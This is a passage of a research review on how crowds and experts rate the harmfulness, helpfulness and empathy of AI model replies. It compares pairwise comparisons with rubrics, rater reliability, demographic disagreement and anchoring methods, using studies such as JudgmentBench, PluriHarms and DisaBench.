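Disagreement among experts can limit how closely a crowd can match their scores. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, three psychiatrists used a five-point rubric to score 360 AI responses to mental-health messages on eight qualities. Although they had first spent 90 minutes practising together and discussing their differences, the reliability of a single psychiatrist's scores ranged from only 0.087 to 0.295, depending on the quality.

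For severity of harm, the reliability was 0.186 for one psychiatrist and 0.406 for the average of all three. Suppose a crowd's scores had a reliability of 0.9 and would agree perfectly with the psychiatrists' scores if neither had measurement error. By the formula, the crowd's scores would correlate at about 0.60 with the panel's average and 0.41 with one psychiatrist's scores. A researcher who expected a correlation near 1 would wrongly conclude that the crowd had failed.

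These reliabilities may understate how well the psychiatrists agree on ranking, for two reasons. The statistic counts it as error when one psychiatrist is always a point stricter than another, even though both would rank the responses in the same order. The responses may also have differed little in harm, in which case small disagreements would lower the reliability more. One psychiatrist's average severity score was 4.73 out of 5, which leaves little room for variation. The paper describes a high score on this scale as good in one place and as more harmful in another, so it's unclear whether that psychiatrist found the responses unusually safe or unusually dangerous.

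Averaging the scores of about 18 psychiatrists would raise the reliability for severity to 0.8 if their disagreements were random, but many were consistent. When scoring how clearly a response stated the limits of an AI system, psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, while psychiatrist A used 3, 4 and 5. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that A scored 4.

Interviews explained the difference. C gave a high score only when a response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Adding more psychiatrists would make the average more stable, but it would still depend on how many of them held each standard. Pairwise comparison wouldn't help much either. C thought nearly all the responses had the same fault, so C would have had little reason to choose one over another.

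The psychiatrists also didn't clearly separate the rubric's criteria. Their scores for severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.914, which suggests that they scored both by an overall impression of risk. A crowd could therefore match a panel's rubric scores without using the rubric's criteria.

A second group of experts is a useful benchmark for a crowd. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a second human panel rescored 30 cases, and a group of model judges matched the first panel more closely than the second panel did. The models' Spearman correlations with the first panel ranged from 0.52 to 0.68. The second panel's result is less certain because the models scored 300 cases. A correlation of 0.5 between a crowd and a panel may still be respectable if another panel would do no better.

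### Lawyers who used both methods

We can only tell whether rubrics and comparisons produce the same ranking if the same kind of rater uses both. *JudgmentBench*, which Yang and colleagues released in May 2026, does this for 30 legal tasks, such as drafting questions for a client interview. Harvey, a legal AI company, supplied the tasks and a rubric for each, which legal experts had written and reviewed. The raters were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience.

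The researchers needed a standard of quality that didn't come from either method, because a method that supplied the standard would win by definition. They therefore created the differences in quality themselves, by instructing a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write drafts that were "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities, including precision, completeness and the handling of ambiguity. It wrote 50 drafts at each level for every task.

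For each task, a lawyer received one draft from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared the three possible pairs. Lawyers alternated between the methods from task to task. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

| Result | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judgements that favoured the better draft | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Pairs of quality levels in the right order after pooling | 91% | 57% |
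| Average Spearman correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |

For rubrics, the first row shows how often the better draft scored higher, with ties counting as half. For the other rows, the researchers combined all the lawyers' judgements on a task before ranking its three levels. They used a Bradley–Terry model for the comparisons and average scores for the rubrics.

The gap between 0.908 and 0.150 looks much larger than the gap between 66.9% and 54.2%, mainly because the comparisons were pooled. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels. If 17 independent judgements are each right 66.9% of the time, the majority is right 93% of the time, compared with 64% if each is right 54.2% of the time. Pooling therefore widens a gap of 13 percentage points to 29, which is close to what happened in the study.

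The other reason is that accuracy and correlation use different scales. Getting half of the pairs right, as expected from guessing, gives a correlation of around 0, and getting all of them right gives 1. Each percentage point of accuracy above 50% adds about 0.02 to the correlation, so the gap looks twice as large when measured by correlation.

An individual lawyer's comparisons can be unreliable despite a correlation of 0.908. When two lawyers compared the same two levels of quality, usually in different drafts, they favoured the same level only 55.3% of the time. The 66.9% is therefore the more relevant figure for someone who plans to ask one expert to compare a few drafts.

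### Why the rubrics did poorly

The rubrics often failed to distinguish the drafts. When Yang and colleagues compared two drafts from different levels on a single criterion, both received the same points about three-quarters of the time. In five rubrics they checked closely, 80% of the criteria matched one of the six intended qualities, but most of those matched completeness. A draft that was more precise or handled ambiguity better might therefore have gained few extra points.

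How a rubric combines its points can matter as much as its criteria. When a model judge, GPT-5.4, used the same rubrics, better drafts earned more points but also lost more to penalties. The excellent drafts had a higher average score than the intermediate ones in only 37% of tasks. Ignoring the penalties raised this to 83%. For the lawyers' scores, it raised the figure only from 57% to 63%, so penalties don't explain much of the lawyers' result.

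The intended order is also questionable, because it came from instructions to a language model. All six qualities rose and fell together, whereas a real draft may be precise but incomplete. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience favoured the draft that was meant to be better in only 55.7% of comparisons. They may have read less carefully, or they may have disagreed with the standard of excellence reflected in the drafts.

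Length is an even larger problem. After the researchers rewrote the weaker drafts to make them longer than the better ones, lawyers judged 300 of the pairs again, and the share choosing the excellent draft fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If length affects choices as the researchers assume, the share would be about 57% for drafts of equal length. That is close to the 54.2% for rubrics, though the 57% covers only pairs with an excellent draft. The study reports no human rubric scores for the rewritten drafts, so it doesn't show whether comparison would still do better than rubrics if length didn't favor the better draft.

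*JudgmentBench* therefore shows that comparisons recovered this particular order better than these particular rubrics did. A better rubric might have narrowed the gap. Every rater was a lawyer, so the study also provides no direct evidence about non-expert crowds.

The lawyers' comparisons and their rubric scores produced different orders, which makes it harder to compare a crowd with experts. A crowd that reproduced the lawyers' comparisons perfectly would probably still correlate poorly with their rubric scores, and a researcher might attribute the gap to the crowd's lack of training. To separate the effect of training from the effect of the method, researchers would need experts to compare pairs as well, or the crowd to use the rubric.

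### What rubrics provide that comparisons don't

A rubric can give raters knowledge they lack. Once a specialist writes the emergency rule for feverish babies into the rubric, an untrained rater can check whether a reply includes it just by reading carefully.

Rubric scores are also easier to audit, because a developer can see which criterion a reply lost points on, then fix the fault or dispute the criterion. A low position in a crowd ranking shows only that raters tended to find other replies better.

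Most importantly for safety, graders using a rubric can fail all ten replies in a dangerous set, whereas a ranking still puts one of them first as the "least harmful".

Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, express this difference mathematically. In their model, a rater gives an item a thumbs-up or thumbs-down by comparing it with a hidden threshold:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \Phi\big(\beta_1(\theta_i - \theta_j)\big), \qquad P(i \text{ gets a thumbs-up}) = \Phi\big(\beta_0(\theta_i - \theta_0)\big)$$

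Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of item $i$, $\theta_0$ is the threshold, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_0$ describe how precise comparisons and ratings are. $\Phi$ is the normal curve from Thurstone's model. If every item becomes worse by the same amount, the comparisons stay the same but the ratings change, because every item has moved down relative to the threshold.

Goldberger and Rudi want to pick the best few items from a large pool, such as job applicants, so the average quality doesn't matter to them. They suggest using ratings early to find the promising items and comparisons later to order them. They deliberately designed their program to give no credit for learning about the average, because doing so would favour ratings without improving the choice. A safety team would need to change this, because it needs the average to tell ten dangerous replies from ten safe ones.

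Another way to learn about the level is to add options to the comparison. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), people who compared two samples of computer-generated speech could choose either one, "Both Good" or "Both Bad". Raters comparing replies for harm could also answer "both harmful". But a cautious rater will choose "both harmful" more often than a relaxed one, which brings back the private thresholds that comparison was meant to remove.

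### Turning an order into a cut-off

Anchors, which are items whose scores experts already agree on, can supply a threshold that is the same for everyone. Researchers mix the anchors with the other items, let raters compare them all, and use the anchors' positions to convert the ranking into scores.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* combines pairwise comparisons with ratings to score 150 Chinese paintings. Fifteen experts, five for each of three kinds of painting, rated the paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and 0 when there is no agreement, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The researchers therefore took the order mainly from the comparisons and the scale from the ratings. They anchored the scale with paintings at different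 levels that the experts had rated with little disagreement.

During the fit, the program pulls each anchor towards the position that matches its agreed rating. It then converts every painting's position $q$ into a score $\hat{s}$ from 1 to 5:

$$\hat{s} = 1 + \frac{4}{1 + e^{-(aq+b)}}$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ stretch and shift the scale so that the anchors' scores come out close to their agreed ratings.

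The same formula could work for harm. Suppose experts agree that three replies have severities of 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale where 5 is the worst, and these anchors score -1, 0 and 1 in the crowd's ranking. The formula then fits exactly with $a \approx 1.1$ and $b = 0$. If the experts consider a severity of 3.5 or more unacceptable, the cut-off is a crowd score of about 0.46.

| Reply | Crowd score | Converted severity | Verdict |
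|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | -1.0 | 2.0 | acceptable |
| Anchor 2 | 0.0 | 3.0 | acceptable |
| New reply F | 0.2 | 3.2 | acceptable |
| New reply G | 0.9 | 3.9 | unacceptable |
| Anchor 3 | 1.0 | 4.0 | unacceptable |

If all the new replies were dangerous, the crowd should place them near or above anchor 3, and all of them would fail.

The painting study calculated scores with both Elo and a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.157 points with anchors and 0.282 without them. Because both methods used the same anchors, this shows that the scores depend little on the formula, but not that they are correct. All the raters were experts, so the study didn't test whether anchors can place a crowd's ranking on an expert scale.

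Anchors can reveal some of a crowd's mistakes. If the crowd ranks an anchor with a severity of 4 below one with a severity of 2, no choice of $a$ and $b$ can fit both properly without reversing the whole scale. As with the known pairs in Crowd-BT, this check works only if the anchors include the kinds of reply that mislead people.

A simpler design uses a single anchor reply that experts consider barely acceptable. Raters compare every new reply with the anchor, and a reply fails if most of them find it more harmful. This replaces the hidden threshold $\theta_0$ with a reply that everyone can read. With nine raters per reply, 100 replies take 900 judgements. However, votes will be almost evenly split on replies about as harmful as the anchor, so those verdicts will be the least certain.

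Experts must also agree on where that line is. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts. Their scores for these responses differed from the average by about 0.6 points, compared with 0.46 for responses about attention-deficit disorder. A safety team that accepts only closely agreed scores as anchors may therefore find the fewest anchors for the subjects where a wrong cut-off could do the most damage.

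## Crowd judgements of harm in model responses

Harm from a model's response is harder to judge than the generosity of a state's welfare rules, which Honaker and colleagues' raters could judge just by reading the rules. The harm happens after someone reads the response, so a rater has to consider how likely and how severe it would be, who would be hurt, and whether the response would change what happens.

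### Who is hurt, and by how much more than before

A reply can hurt the person who asked for it, someone whom that person goes on to harm, or a group of people it describes. Raters' answers depend on whom they have in mind. In *Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), 637 people without specialist training scored how harmful they found AI-generated images themselves and how harmful they thought other people would find them. They consistently gave higher scores for harm to others. Raters who are asked only "Which reply is more harmful?" must each decide whose harm to consider.

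When someone asks for help with something dangerous, the harm also depends on what that person could already do. A reply that sounds alarming but only repeats what is in any encyclopedia may do less harm than a dull one that supplies a detail the person was missing. *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (Atil, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model judge that gave the highest harm score to a reply that only described the setting of a robbery, even though another reply gave more usable details about how to rob someone. The students who rated the same replies did not make this mistake.

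### What a rater needs to know

Harms differ in how much a rater must know to recognise them.

| What the rater must know | Example | Who can usually judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the text says | An insult or a threat | Any attentive reader |
| How the text will affect a particular reader | A long list of outdoor dangers, sent to someone who is afraid to leave home | People who have had the condition, or who treat it |
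| Specialist facts | A wrong drug dose | A physician or pharmacist |
| What the user could already find or do | Technical help with something dangerous | A specialist in that field |

One reply can contain several of these harms. If a reply is rude and also gives a wrong dose, non-expert judges can easily rank it as harmful because of the rudeness rather than the dose.

Specialists can agree closely about technical dangers. In a study by Jin and colleagues, three experts in chemical and biological safety scored fifty replies, and the reliability of a single expert's harm scores was 0.853. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, the reliability of a single psychiatrist's severity scores was 0.186. Part of the gap may come from how much the replies varied in danger. Despite the safety experts' close agreement, one of them was consistently stricter than the other two. No crowd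 scored the same replies, so the study doesn't show how far untrained raters would have differed from the experts.

### When raters can't see the fault

A rater who doesn't know the correct dose of a drug still has to choose between two replies. The easiest way is to answer a simpler question, such as which reply sounds more like a doctor's. Psychologists call this attribute substitution. Most readers recognise a professional tone, so raters in a crowd ranking would share this bias.

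*Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether patients react to dangerous advice. The researchers put 100 questions from a German medical website to ChatGPT. Sixty-four patients gave the answers one to five stars for empathy and usefulness. Three physicians in the relevant specialty also rated each answer and recorded whether it contained potentially harmful advice.

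Sixteen of the 100 answers were flagged by at least one physician. The physicians gave these answers an average of 3.93 stars for usefulness, compared with 4.59 for the rest, but the patients' ratings showed no such difference. Recognising the danger often took specialist knowledge, such as the fact that gallstones larger than 3 cm are more likely to lead to cancer.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Nobody asked the patients about harm, and the physicians who marked the flagged answers down were the same ones who had flagged them. The physicians also hardly agreed on which answers were dangerous, since only one answer received more than one flag. If each physician had flagged answers at random at the same overall rate, about one answer in 100 would have received two or more flags. Some of the flags may have been mistakes, in which case the patients were right not to mark those answers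 down.

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had four physicians check 150 AI-written medical answers, and classed 44% as low in accuracy. In one experiment, 96 online participants each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them. The participants found the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as answers by doctors, and were inclined to follow them. The two kinds of answer did not differ significantly in length, emotional tone or reading difficulty, so these probably don't explain the result. However, an answer counted as low in accuracy even if three physicians said it was "maybe" accurate and the fourth said "yes", so some of these answers may have had only minor faults.

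A more recent study found that laypeople can recognise bad advice. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people fifteen short chatbot conversations about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's high fever. Ten gave accurate advice and five gave inaccurate advice. On a seven-point scale, participants trusted the inaccurate advice about 2 points less. Changing the chatbot's wording from confident to tentative made little difference to trust. But participants generally thought it sounded confident either way, so the contrast may have been too weak to test the effect of tone.

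Depending on the conversation, between 11% and 36% of individual participants accepted the inaccurate advice as accurate. As a group they did much better. Every accurate reply convinced at least 62% of participants and no inaccurate reply convinced more than 36%, so a ranking by these percentages would have put all ten accurate replies above all five inaccurate ones.

This success may depend on the kind of error. No clinician checked the conversations, so the errors were ones the two researchers could recognise from standard medical knowledge. Many participants may have had the same knowledge, whereas fewer people probably know the fact about gallstones. Denecke and Gabarron also asked directly whether the advice was accurate, which may have prompted participants to look for errors. Armbruster and colleagues' patients had no particular reason to do so.

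Even physicians who agree closely on which of two answers is better may not find the same errors. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), three physicians with 1, 4 and 23 years of experience compared answers to 70 questions about drugs, one from ChatGPT 3.5 and one from physicians at a drug information centre. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.943 for which answer was better, but only 0.486 for whether an answer contained a factual error.

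Raters' comments suggest what else affects their judgements of harm. Participants in the image study often mentioned distorted faces, poor image quality, or a picture that didn't match its prompt. One found an image of red paint frightening because most people would take it for blood. Comments were optional, and a third of the participants left none, so the comments show what some people considered but not how much it changed their scores.

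### Students and experts ranking three replies

Atil and colleagues directly compared non-expert and expert rankings of harmful replies. The non-experts were 34 students on a graduate course in language processing, working in 17 pairs. They gave each prompt to three small language models, scored harmless replies 0, and ranked the others from 1 to 3, with 3 as the most harmful. The cleaned data covered 984 prompts.

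The students worked from written criteria, which included discriminatory language, vulgar or violent content, encouragement of self-harm, and leaks of personal information. The researchers left out misinformation because judging it requires outside knowledge. The study therefore mainly covers harms visible in the text, which non-experts should judge best.

Two of the authors acted as experts and rated the replies to 85 of the same prompts. The next table shows how similar the rankings were, measured by rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1.

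| Compared with | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.66 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.53 |

The students were closer to the experts than any of the three model judges were, but they were at least as close to the best model judge as to the experts.

An overlap of 0.66 doesn't establish that the students and the experts agreed well, though it is useful for comparing the students with the model judges. With the settings the researchers chose, the measure compares the top reply on each list, then the top two, then all three, and averages the shares that the lists have in common. If both lists are complete, all three replies always match in the last step, so two exactly opposite rankings score 0.5 and random rankings score 0.67 on average. The study's lists leave out harmless replies, so their chance level is different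 and harder to calculate.

### Who finds a request harmful

Disagreement can also come from raters' values and experience. For *PluriHarms*, 100 online raters in the United States each scored the same 150 requests from 0 to 100. The example for 0 was a question about the weather, and the example for 100 was a request for help with child trafficking. Raters saw the requests one at a time, without replies, so the results apply only indirectly to comparisons between replies.

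Features of the requests explained 27% of the variation in scores. Direct dangers, such as self-harm and harm to children, raised the scores most. Psychological and social harms were associated with lower scores, which suggests that a general crowd may rank these harms below physical ones even when they are serious.

The raters' traits explained only 2.3% of the variation, and including combinations of traits raised this to 6.9%. People who had experienced more abuse online or used social media more often gave higher scores, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. Some traits mattered mainly for particular subjects. For example, race had no clear effect by itself but slightly changed how much weight people gave to harm to children.

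A person's other ratings predicted their scores better than these traits did. Given a rater's scores for 100 requests, GPT-4.1 predicted that person's scores for the other 50 with an average error of 20 points. With the whole group's average scores instead, the error was 25 points. Part of this improvement probably comes from learning how freely the person uses high numbers, which wouldn't matter in pairwise comparison. The rest would come from lasting differences in what people find harmful, which would also affect their choices between two replies.

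### Raters with experience of disability

Some harms are visible mainly to the people they affect. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) studied language models' replies about disability. The researchers, at Microsoft, held workshops with more than 100 disabled people and drew up twelve categories of harm. They then wrote 175 prompts and collected replies to each from three models. Four people with personal experience of disability rated the replies.

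The four raters first scored the prompts for harm from 1 to 5. Some were much stricter than others, with median scores ranging from 2 to 4, but they ranked the twelve categories almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. Every category contained at least ten prompts, so disagreements about single prompts could average out.

The raters agreed much less about the models' replies. Two of them labelled each of the 525 replies harmful or safe, and they disagreed on 143 (27%). Kappa averaged 0.31. Agreement was highest for stereotyping and for physical harm, such as advising a blind person to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg is cooked. It was lowest for replies that expressed pity (kappa 0.09) and replies that ignored a relevant disability (0.18). The correlation of 0.99 therefore does not show that people with relevant experience would put individual replies in the same order.

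Kim and colleagues argue that people with lived experience notice harms that standard safety tests miss. As evidence, they report that two automatic filters for abusive content caught only 1% and 2% of the replies that raters had labelled harmful. A fifth rater, who had expertise in testing AI systems but no lived experience of disability, settled the 143 disputed replies and called 57 of them harmful.

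The fifth rater's decisions are weak evidence for the argument. Exactly one of the two original raters had called each disputed reply harmful, so choosing between them at random would have produced about 72 harmful labels. The fifth rater gave somewhat fewer, but was only one person and judged only disputed replies. No general crowd rated the replies, so it is still unclear how many of these harms untrained raters would have missed.

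### Differences between and within groups

DICES, a 2023 dataset, has far more raters per item. In its main part, 112 crowd raters from ten groups, defined by race and gender, judged the same 350 conversations with a Google chatbot. A conversation counted as unsafe for a rater if they thought it met any of five criteria, including harm, unfair bias and misinformation. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, cite an earlier analysis that found White men more likely to call conversations safe and Latinx and multiracial raters more likely to call them unsafe.

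Movva and colleagues asked whether GPT-4's safety scores matched some groups' ratings better than others. They correlated each person's ratings with GPT-4's and measured how much these correlations varied. The standard deviation was 0.107 among all raters and between 0.075 and 0.132 within individual groups, so a rater's race and gender did little to predict how closely that person agreed with GPT-4. This doesn't contradict the earlier analysis, because groups can differ in how often they call conversations unsafe and still match a model equally well. The researchers also warn that the dataset is too small to rule out group differences in agreement with GPT-4.

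In the same study, most raters considered 27 conversations unsafe that GPT-4 rated safe. In 17 of these, the chatbot had given apparently harmless advice about medical, legal, financial or personal matters, such as recommending honest communication in a relationship. The raters may have been reacting to the subject rather than the advice. They may also have been following their instructions, which were not published in full.

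DICES and the later image study share several researchers. In the image study, the size of the gap between judged harm to oneself and judged harm to others varied between demographic groups. Differences between groups therefore depend partly on whether raters are asked about harm to themselves or to others.

### Noise or information

Researchers differ on how to handle disagreement among raters. The traditional approach is to average the answers or take the majority, which is sensible if the differences are random error. It also gives a company the single answer it needs to decide whether to release each reply. Demographic traits explain little of the variation in *PluriHarms*, and Movva and colleagues found wide variation within groups. Both findings offer some support for this approach.

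The opposing view is that disagreement can reveal who bears the harm. A reply that insults a small minority may seem acceptable to most raters because it does not target them. Movva and colleagues suggest that a group that finds a conversation more unsafe than others do may be at greater risk, and that a system could defer to that group's judgement. Averaging can also produce a score that no rater agrees with. If half the raters score a reply 1 for harm and half score it 5, the average is 3. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* makes this objection to averaging psychiatrists' scores, since the average may not reflect any psychiatrist's clinical judgement.

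Group membership can explain little of the overall variation in judgements but much of the variation on a few replies. For example, two groups may agree on 95 replies out of 100 and hold opposite views on the other five, which may be the ones that harm one of the groups.

Deferring to the affected group doesn't fully solve the problem either. The raters in *DisaBench* all had experience of disability and still hardly agreed about pity. There are also two reasons to defer. One is that the group's members know more about what a reply will do to them, which researchers could check by studying its effects. The other is that the people who would be harmed should have more say in how much risk is acceptable, which is a question of fairness that more data on the effects wouldn't answer.

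If raters make the same choice when they see a pair again, and raters with similar experience choose alike, the disagreement between raters isn't random, and averaging their judgements will hide a real division in the crowd.

### One ranking for two groups

Suppose 100 people compare four replies to a man who says he feels unsafe leaving his house. Fifty have had an anxiety disorder and fifty have not. Each person judges all six pairs, and everyone within a group gives the same judgements. In the table, rank 1 is the most harmful.

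| Reply | Rank without the disorder | Rank with the disorder | Share of all votes won | Pooled rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: swears at him but suggests a short walk | 1 | 4 | 50% | 2= |
| B: tells him the fear is his own fault | 2 | 2 | 67% | 1 |
| C: changes the subject | 3 | 3 | 33% | 4 |
| D: politely lists everything that could go wrong outside | 4 | 1 | 50% | 2= |

The first group is most troubled by the swearing in A. The second group thinks that A may help him go out and that D will strengthen his fear.

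The pooled ranking ranks B most harmful and C least harmful, although neither group agrees with either placement. It also ties A and D, which every rater places at opposite ends of the scale. Its Spearman correlation with each group's own ranking is only about 0.32.

A Bradley–Terry fit to the pooled votes gives B a score of +0.53, A and D scores of 0, and C a score of -0.53. All of the raters were certain, even though the small gaps between the scores suggest that they were unsure.

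An ordinary crowd would contain fewer people who have had an anxiety disorder. Once the others cast more than two-thirds of the votes, the pooled ranking is identical to theirs. Reply D then comes last, although people who have had the disorder consider it the most harmful. An adaptive procedure searching for the most harmful reply would soon stop testing D, so it would collect few further votes that could reveal the disagreement.

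The solution is to recruit enough people from each group to produce a separate ranking for each. A cautious company could then review any reply that either group ranks near the top. This approach costs more with each added group, and the company would probably withhold more harmless replies. The researchers must also decide beforehand which groups to recruit, and the results from DICES and *PluriHarms* suggest that standard demographic categories may not be the most useful.

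### The missing study

No published study appears to combine crowd comparisons of model replies for harm, adaptive selection of the pairs, and expert rubric scores for the same replies. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025) has some of these elements. It tests systems that look up documents before they answer. In the study, 420 crowd workers compared responses in 1,352 pairs, with five workers per pair. A check of a sample against expert judgements found no evidence of systematic failure. But the workers judged how useful the responses were, not how harmful, and they compared every pair of responses on each topic, so the design was not adaptive.

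*The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* also argues that most of the workers judging a pair are unlikely to all get it wrong, because different workers judge each pair. This is true of random errors but not of a shared bias.

Without a study that combines all the parts, conclusions about crowds and harm rest on evidence from other tasks.

| Claim | Closest evidence | What is inferred |
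|---|---|---|
| Adaptive comparison recovers a crowd's own order of harm | Simulated votes, and school essays and mathematics work judged by teachers and examiners | Crowd votes on harmful replies behave in a similar way |
| Crowds and experts rank visible harms alike | Atil and colleagues' students, who ranked three replies using written criteria | Crowd raters comparing pairs without criteria would do about as well |
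| Crowds misjudge harms that need specialist knowledge | Ratings of usefulness, validity and trust in Armbruster and colleagues and Shekar and colleagues | The same happens when the question is which reply is more harmful |
| Extra raters don't correct these mistakes | Sun and Dance's experiments with idioms and puzzles | Misconceptions about medicine and other specialist subjects are just as widely shared |

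The third inference is the most open to challenge, because Denecke and Gabarron's participants distinguished good advice from bad when asked about accuracy. Asking which reply is more harmful might also make raters look harder for faults, but they would still need to know the correct dose to notice a wrong one.

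## Crowd judgements of helpfulness, empathy and other qualities

Almost anyone can say which of two answers is easier to follow, so crowds may judge some parts of helpfulness better than they judge technical harms. But helpfulness also depends partly on truth, which crowds have the same difficulty judging as they do recognising a wrong dose.

### Seven questions about each pair of answers

The most direct pairwise test is *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, by Gienapp and colleagues, in which crowd workers compared answers written from retrieved documents. Each of the 65 topics had six answers of about 250 words. People wrote three and the language model GPT-4o wrote three, in each case a bulleted list, an essay and a news article. Workers compared all 15 pairs of answers for each topic, or 975 pairs in total. They also saw 377 of these in reverse order, which brought the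 total to 1,352. Five workers answered seven questions about each pair, giving 47,320 judgements.

The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for each question, first for all the data and then after two corrections.

| Which response... | All workers | Without the weakest workers | Also without near-tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| better answers the query? | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| is easier to follow? | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
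| has a more consistent writing style? | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| looks at more aspects of the topic? | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| explains things in more detail? | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| is clearer about how different views fit together? | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| is better overall? | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Workers agreed most about coverage, probably because a reader can look for extra points and details in the text. They agreed least about style.

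The last question had no neutral option, so its alpha is easy to interpret. If chance agreement is 50%, an alpha of 0.17 means that two workers chose the same response just under 59% of the time. This agreement is low, but a majority vote can still be fairly reliable. If all pairs were equally difficult, each worker would pick the crowd's favourite about 71% of the time, and a majority of five would pick it about 84%.

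The corrections raise agreement partly because they remove sources of disagreement. The researchers estimated each worker's competence much as Crowd-BT does and removed roughly the lowest quarter, who may have included careful dissenters like Carla. They also removed the pairs on which most questions produced no majority, about a fifth of the total. The average agreement of 0.48 therefore describes like-minded workers judging clear pairs, and the uncorrected 0.19 is a better guide to what one new worker will add.

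Workers agreed more when comparing answers in pairs than when scoring them one at a time. They scored 47 of the answers on four-point scales, with an alpha of 0.21, compared with 0.41 for pairs after the same correction for weak workers. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two samples differ and alpha depends on how much the answers vary. However, this result comes from real workers, whereas Narimanzadeh and colleagues showed the advantage of comparison over labels only in simulations.

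Workers also showed little sign of a halo effect. Kendall's correlations between the answers to the seven questions ranged from 0.18 to 0.57, which suggests that workers did distinguish between qualities such as how broad an answer is and how easy it is to follow.

Workers rated GPT-4o's answers higher for overall quality than the human ones, with averages of 4.2 and 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 6. They also tended to find GPT-4o's answers easier to follow, although a standard readability formula placed them at university level and the human answers at high-school level. The formula measures only word and sentence length, so the workers may have been responding to better organisation.

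None of this shows that the preferred answers were true. Gienapp and colleagues left out factual correctness because judging it would mean checking each answer closely against its sources.

### What the expert check and the model judge add

Three of the researchers acted as experts and judged 30 of the near-tied pairs, using the same questions as the crowd. The experts' average alpha was 0.03, and the crowd's alpha on near-tied pairs was -0.07, so neither group agreed much more than chance. The experts chose the neutral option more often than the crowd workers, who tended to avoid it.

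This check shows that the hard pairs were hard for everyone. It provides almost no evidence about shared bias, which would appear in pairs where most workers confidently chose the answer that experts consider worse. The finding of "no evidence for systematic failure" is therefore much weaker than it sounds.

GPT-4o also judged a sample of the pairs, with the same instructions as the workers. Its agreement with the crowd's combined answers (alpha) was between 0.00 and 0.16, depending on the question and on whether it answered all seven at once. Its answers to different questions correlated at 0.64 to 0.86, so they seem to reflect one general preference.

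Gienapp and colleagues conclude that models fail to judge correctly, but this conclusion assumes that the crowd's answers are correct. GPT-4o also wrote half of the responses, so it may have favoured its own style when judging. The version they tested dates from August 2024, and later models might do better.

### Scoring empathy by experts' criteria

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) used experts as the standard instead, and the crowd did badly. The study used 200 conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. The 21 scoring criteria came from four published or new frameworks and included whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more. The experts were three of the paper's authors, all communication specialists.

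The measure of agreement was weighted kappa, which counts a two-point disagreement as four times as serious as a one-point disagreement. The median kappa was 0.58 between individual experts, 0.60 between the experts' median score and a model judge (Gemini 2.5 Pro), and 0.33 between the experts' median score and the crowd's average. The paper gives a range of 0.10 to 0.63 for the crowd in one place and a median of 0.20 in another, but in its detailed results the range is 0.12 to 0.70 and the median is 0.33.

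| Criterion | Between experts | Experts and model | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Stays relevant | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Explores the person's experiences | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Gives practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Would make the person feel cared for | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Dismisses the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

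The crowd came closer to the experts than the model did on only three of the 21 criteria: warmth, relevance and fluency. These are everyday judgements, but that may not explain the crowd's success, because the crowd hardly agreed with the experts on "cared for", which is also an everyday phrase.

The model's 0.60 doesn't quite mean it is as good as an expert, because the median of three experts is steadier than one expert's score and so easier to agree with.

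### Why the empathy result may not apply to pairs

Crowd raters gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 criteria. Kumar and colleagues suggest that untrained people give a supporter credit for good intentions, while experts judge the words. Whatever the cause, generous scoring lowers kappa even when the order is perfect. Suppose experts score four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a seven-point scale, and the crowd scores the same replies 3, 4, 5 and 6. The Spearman correlation is 1. The average squared difference is 4, and pairing the scores at random would give 6.5, so

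$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{4}{6.5} \approx 0.38$$

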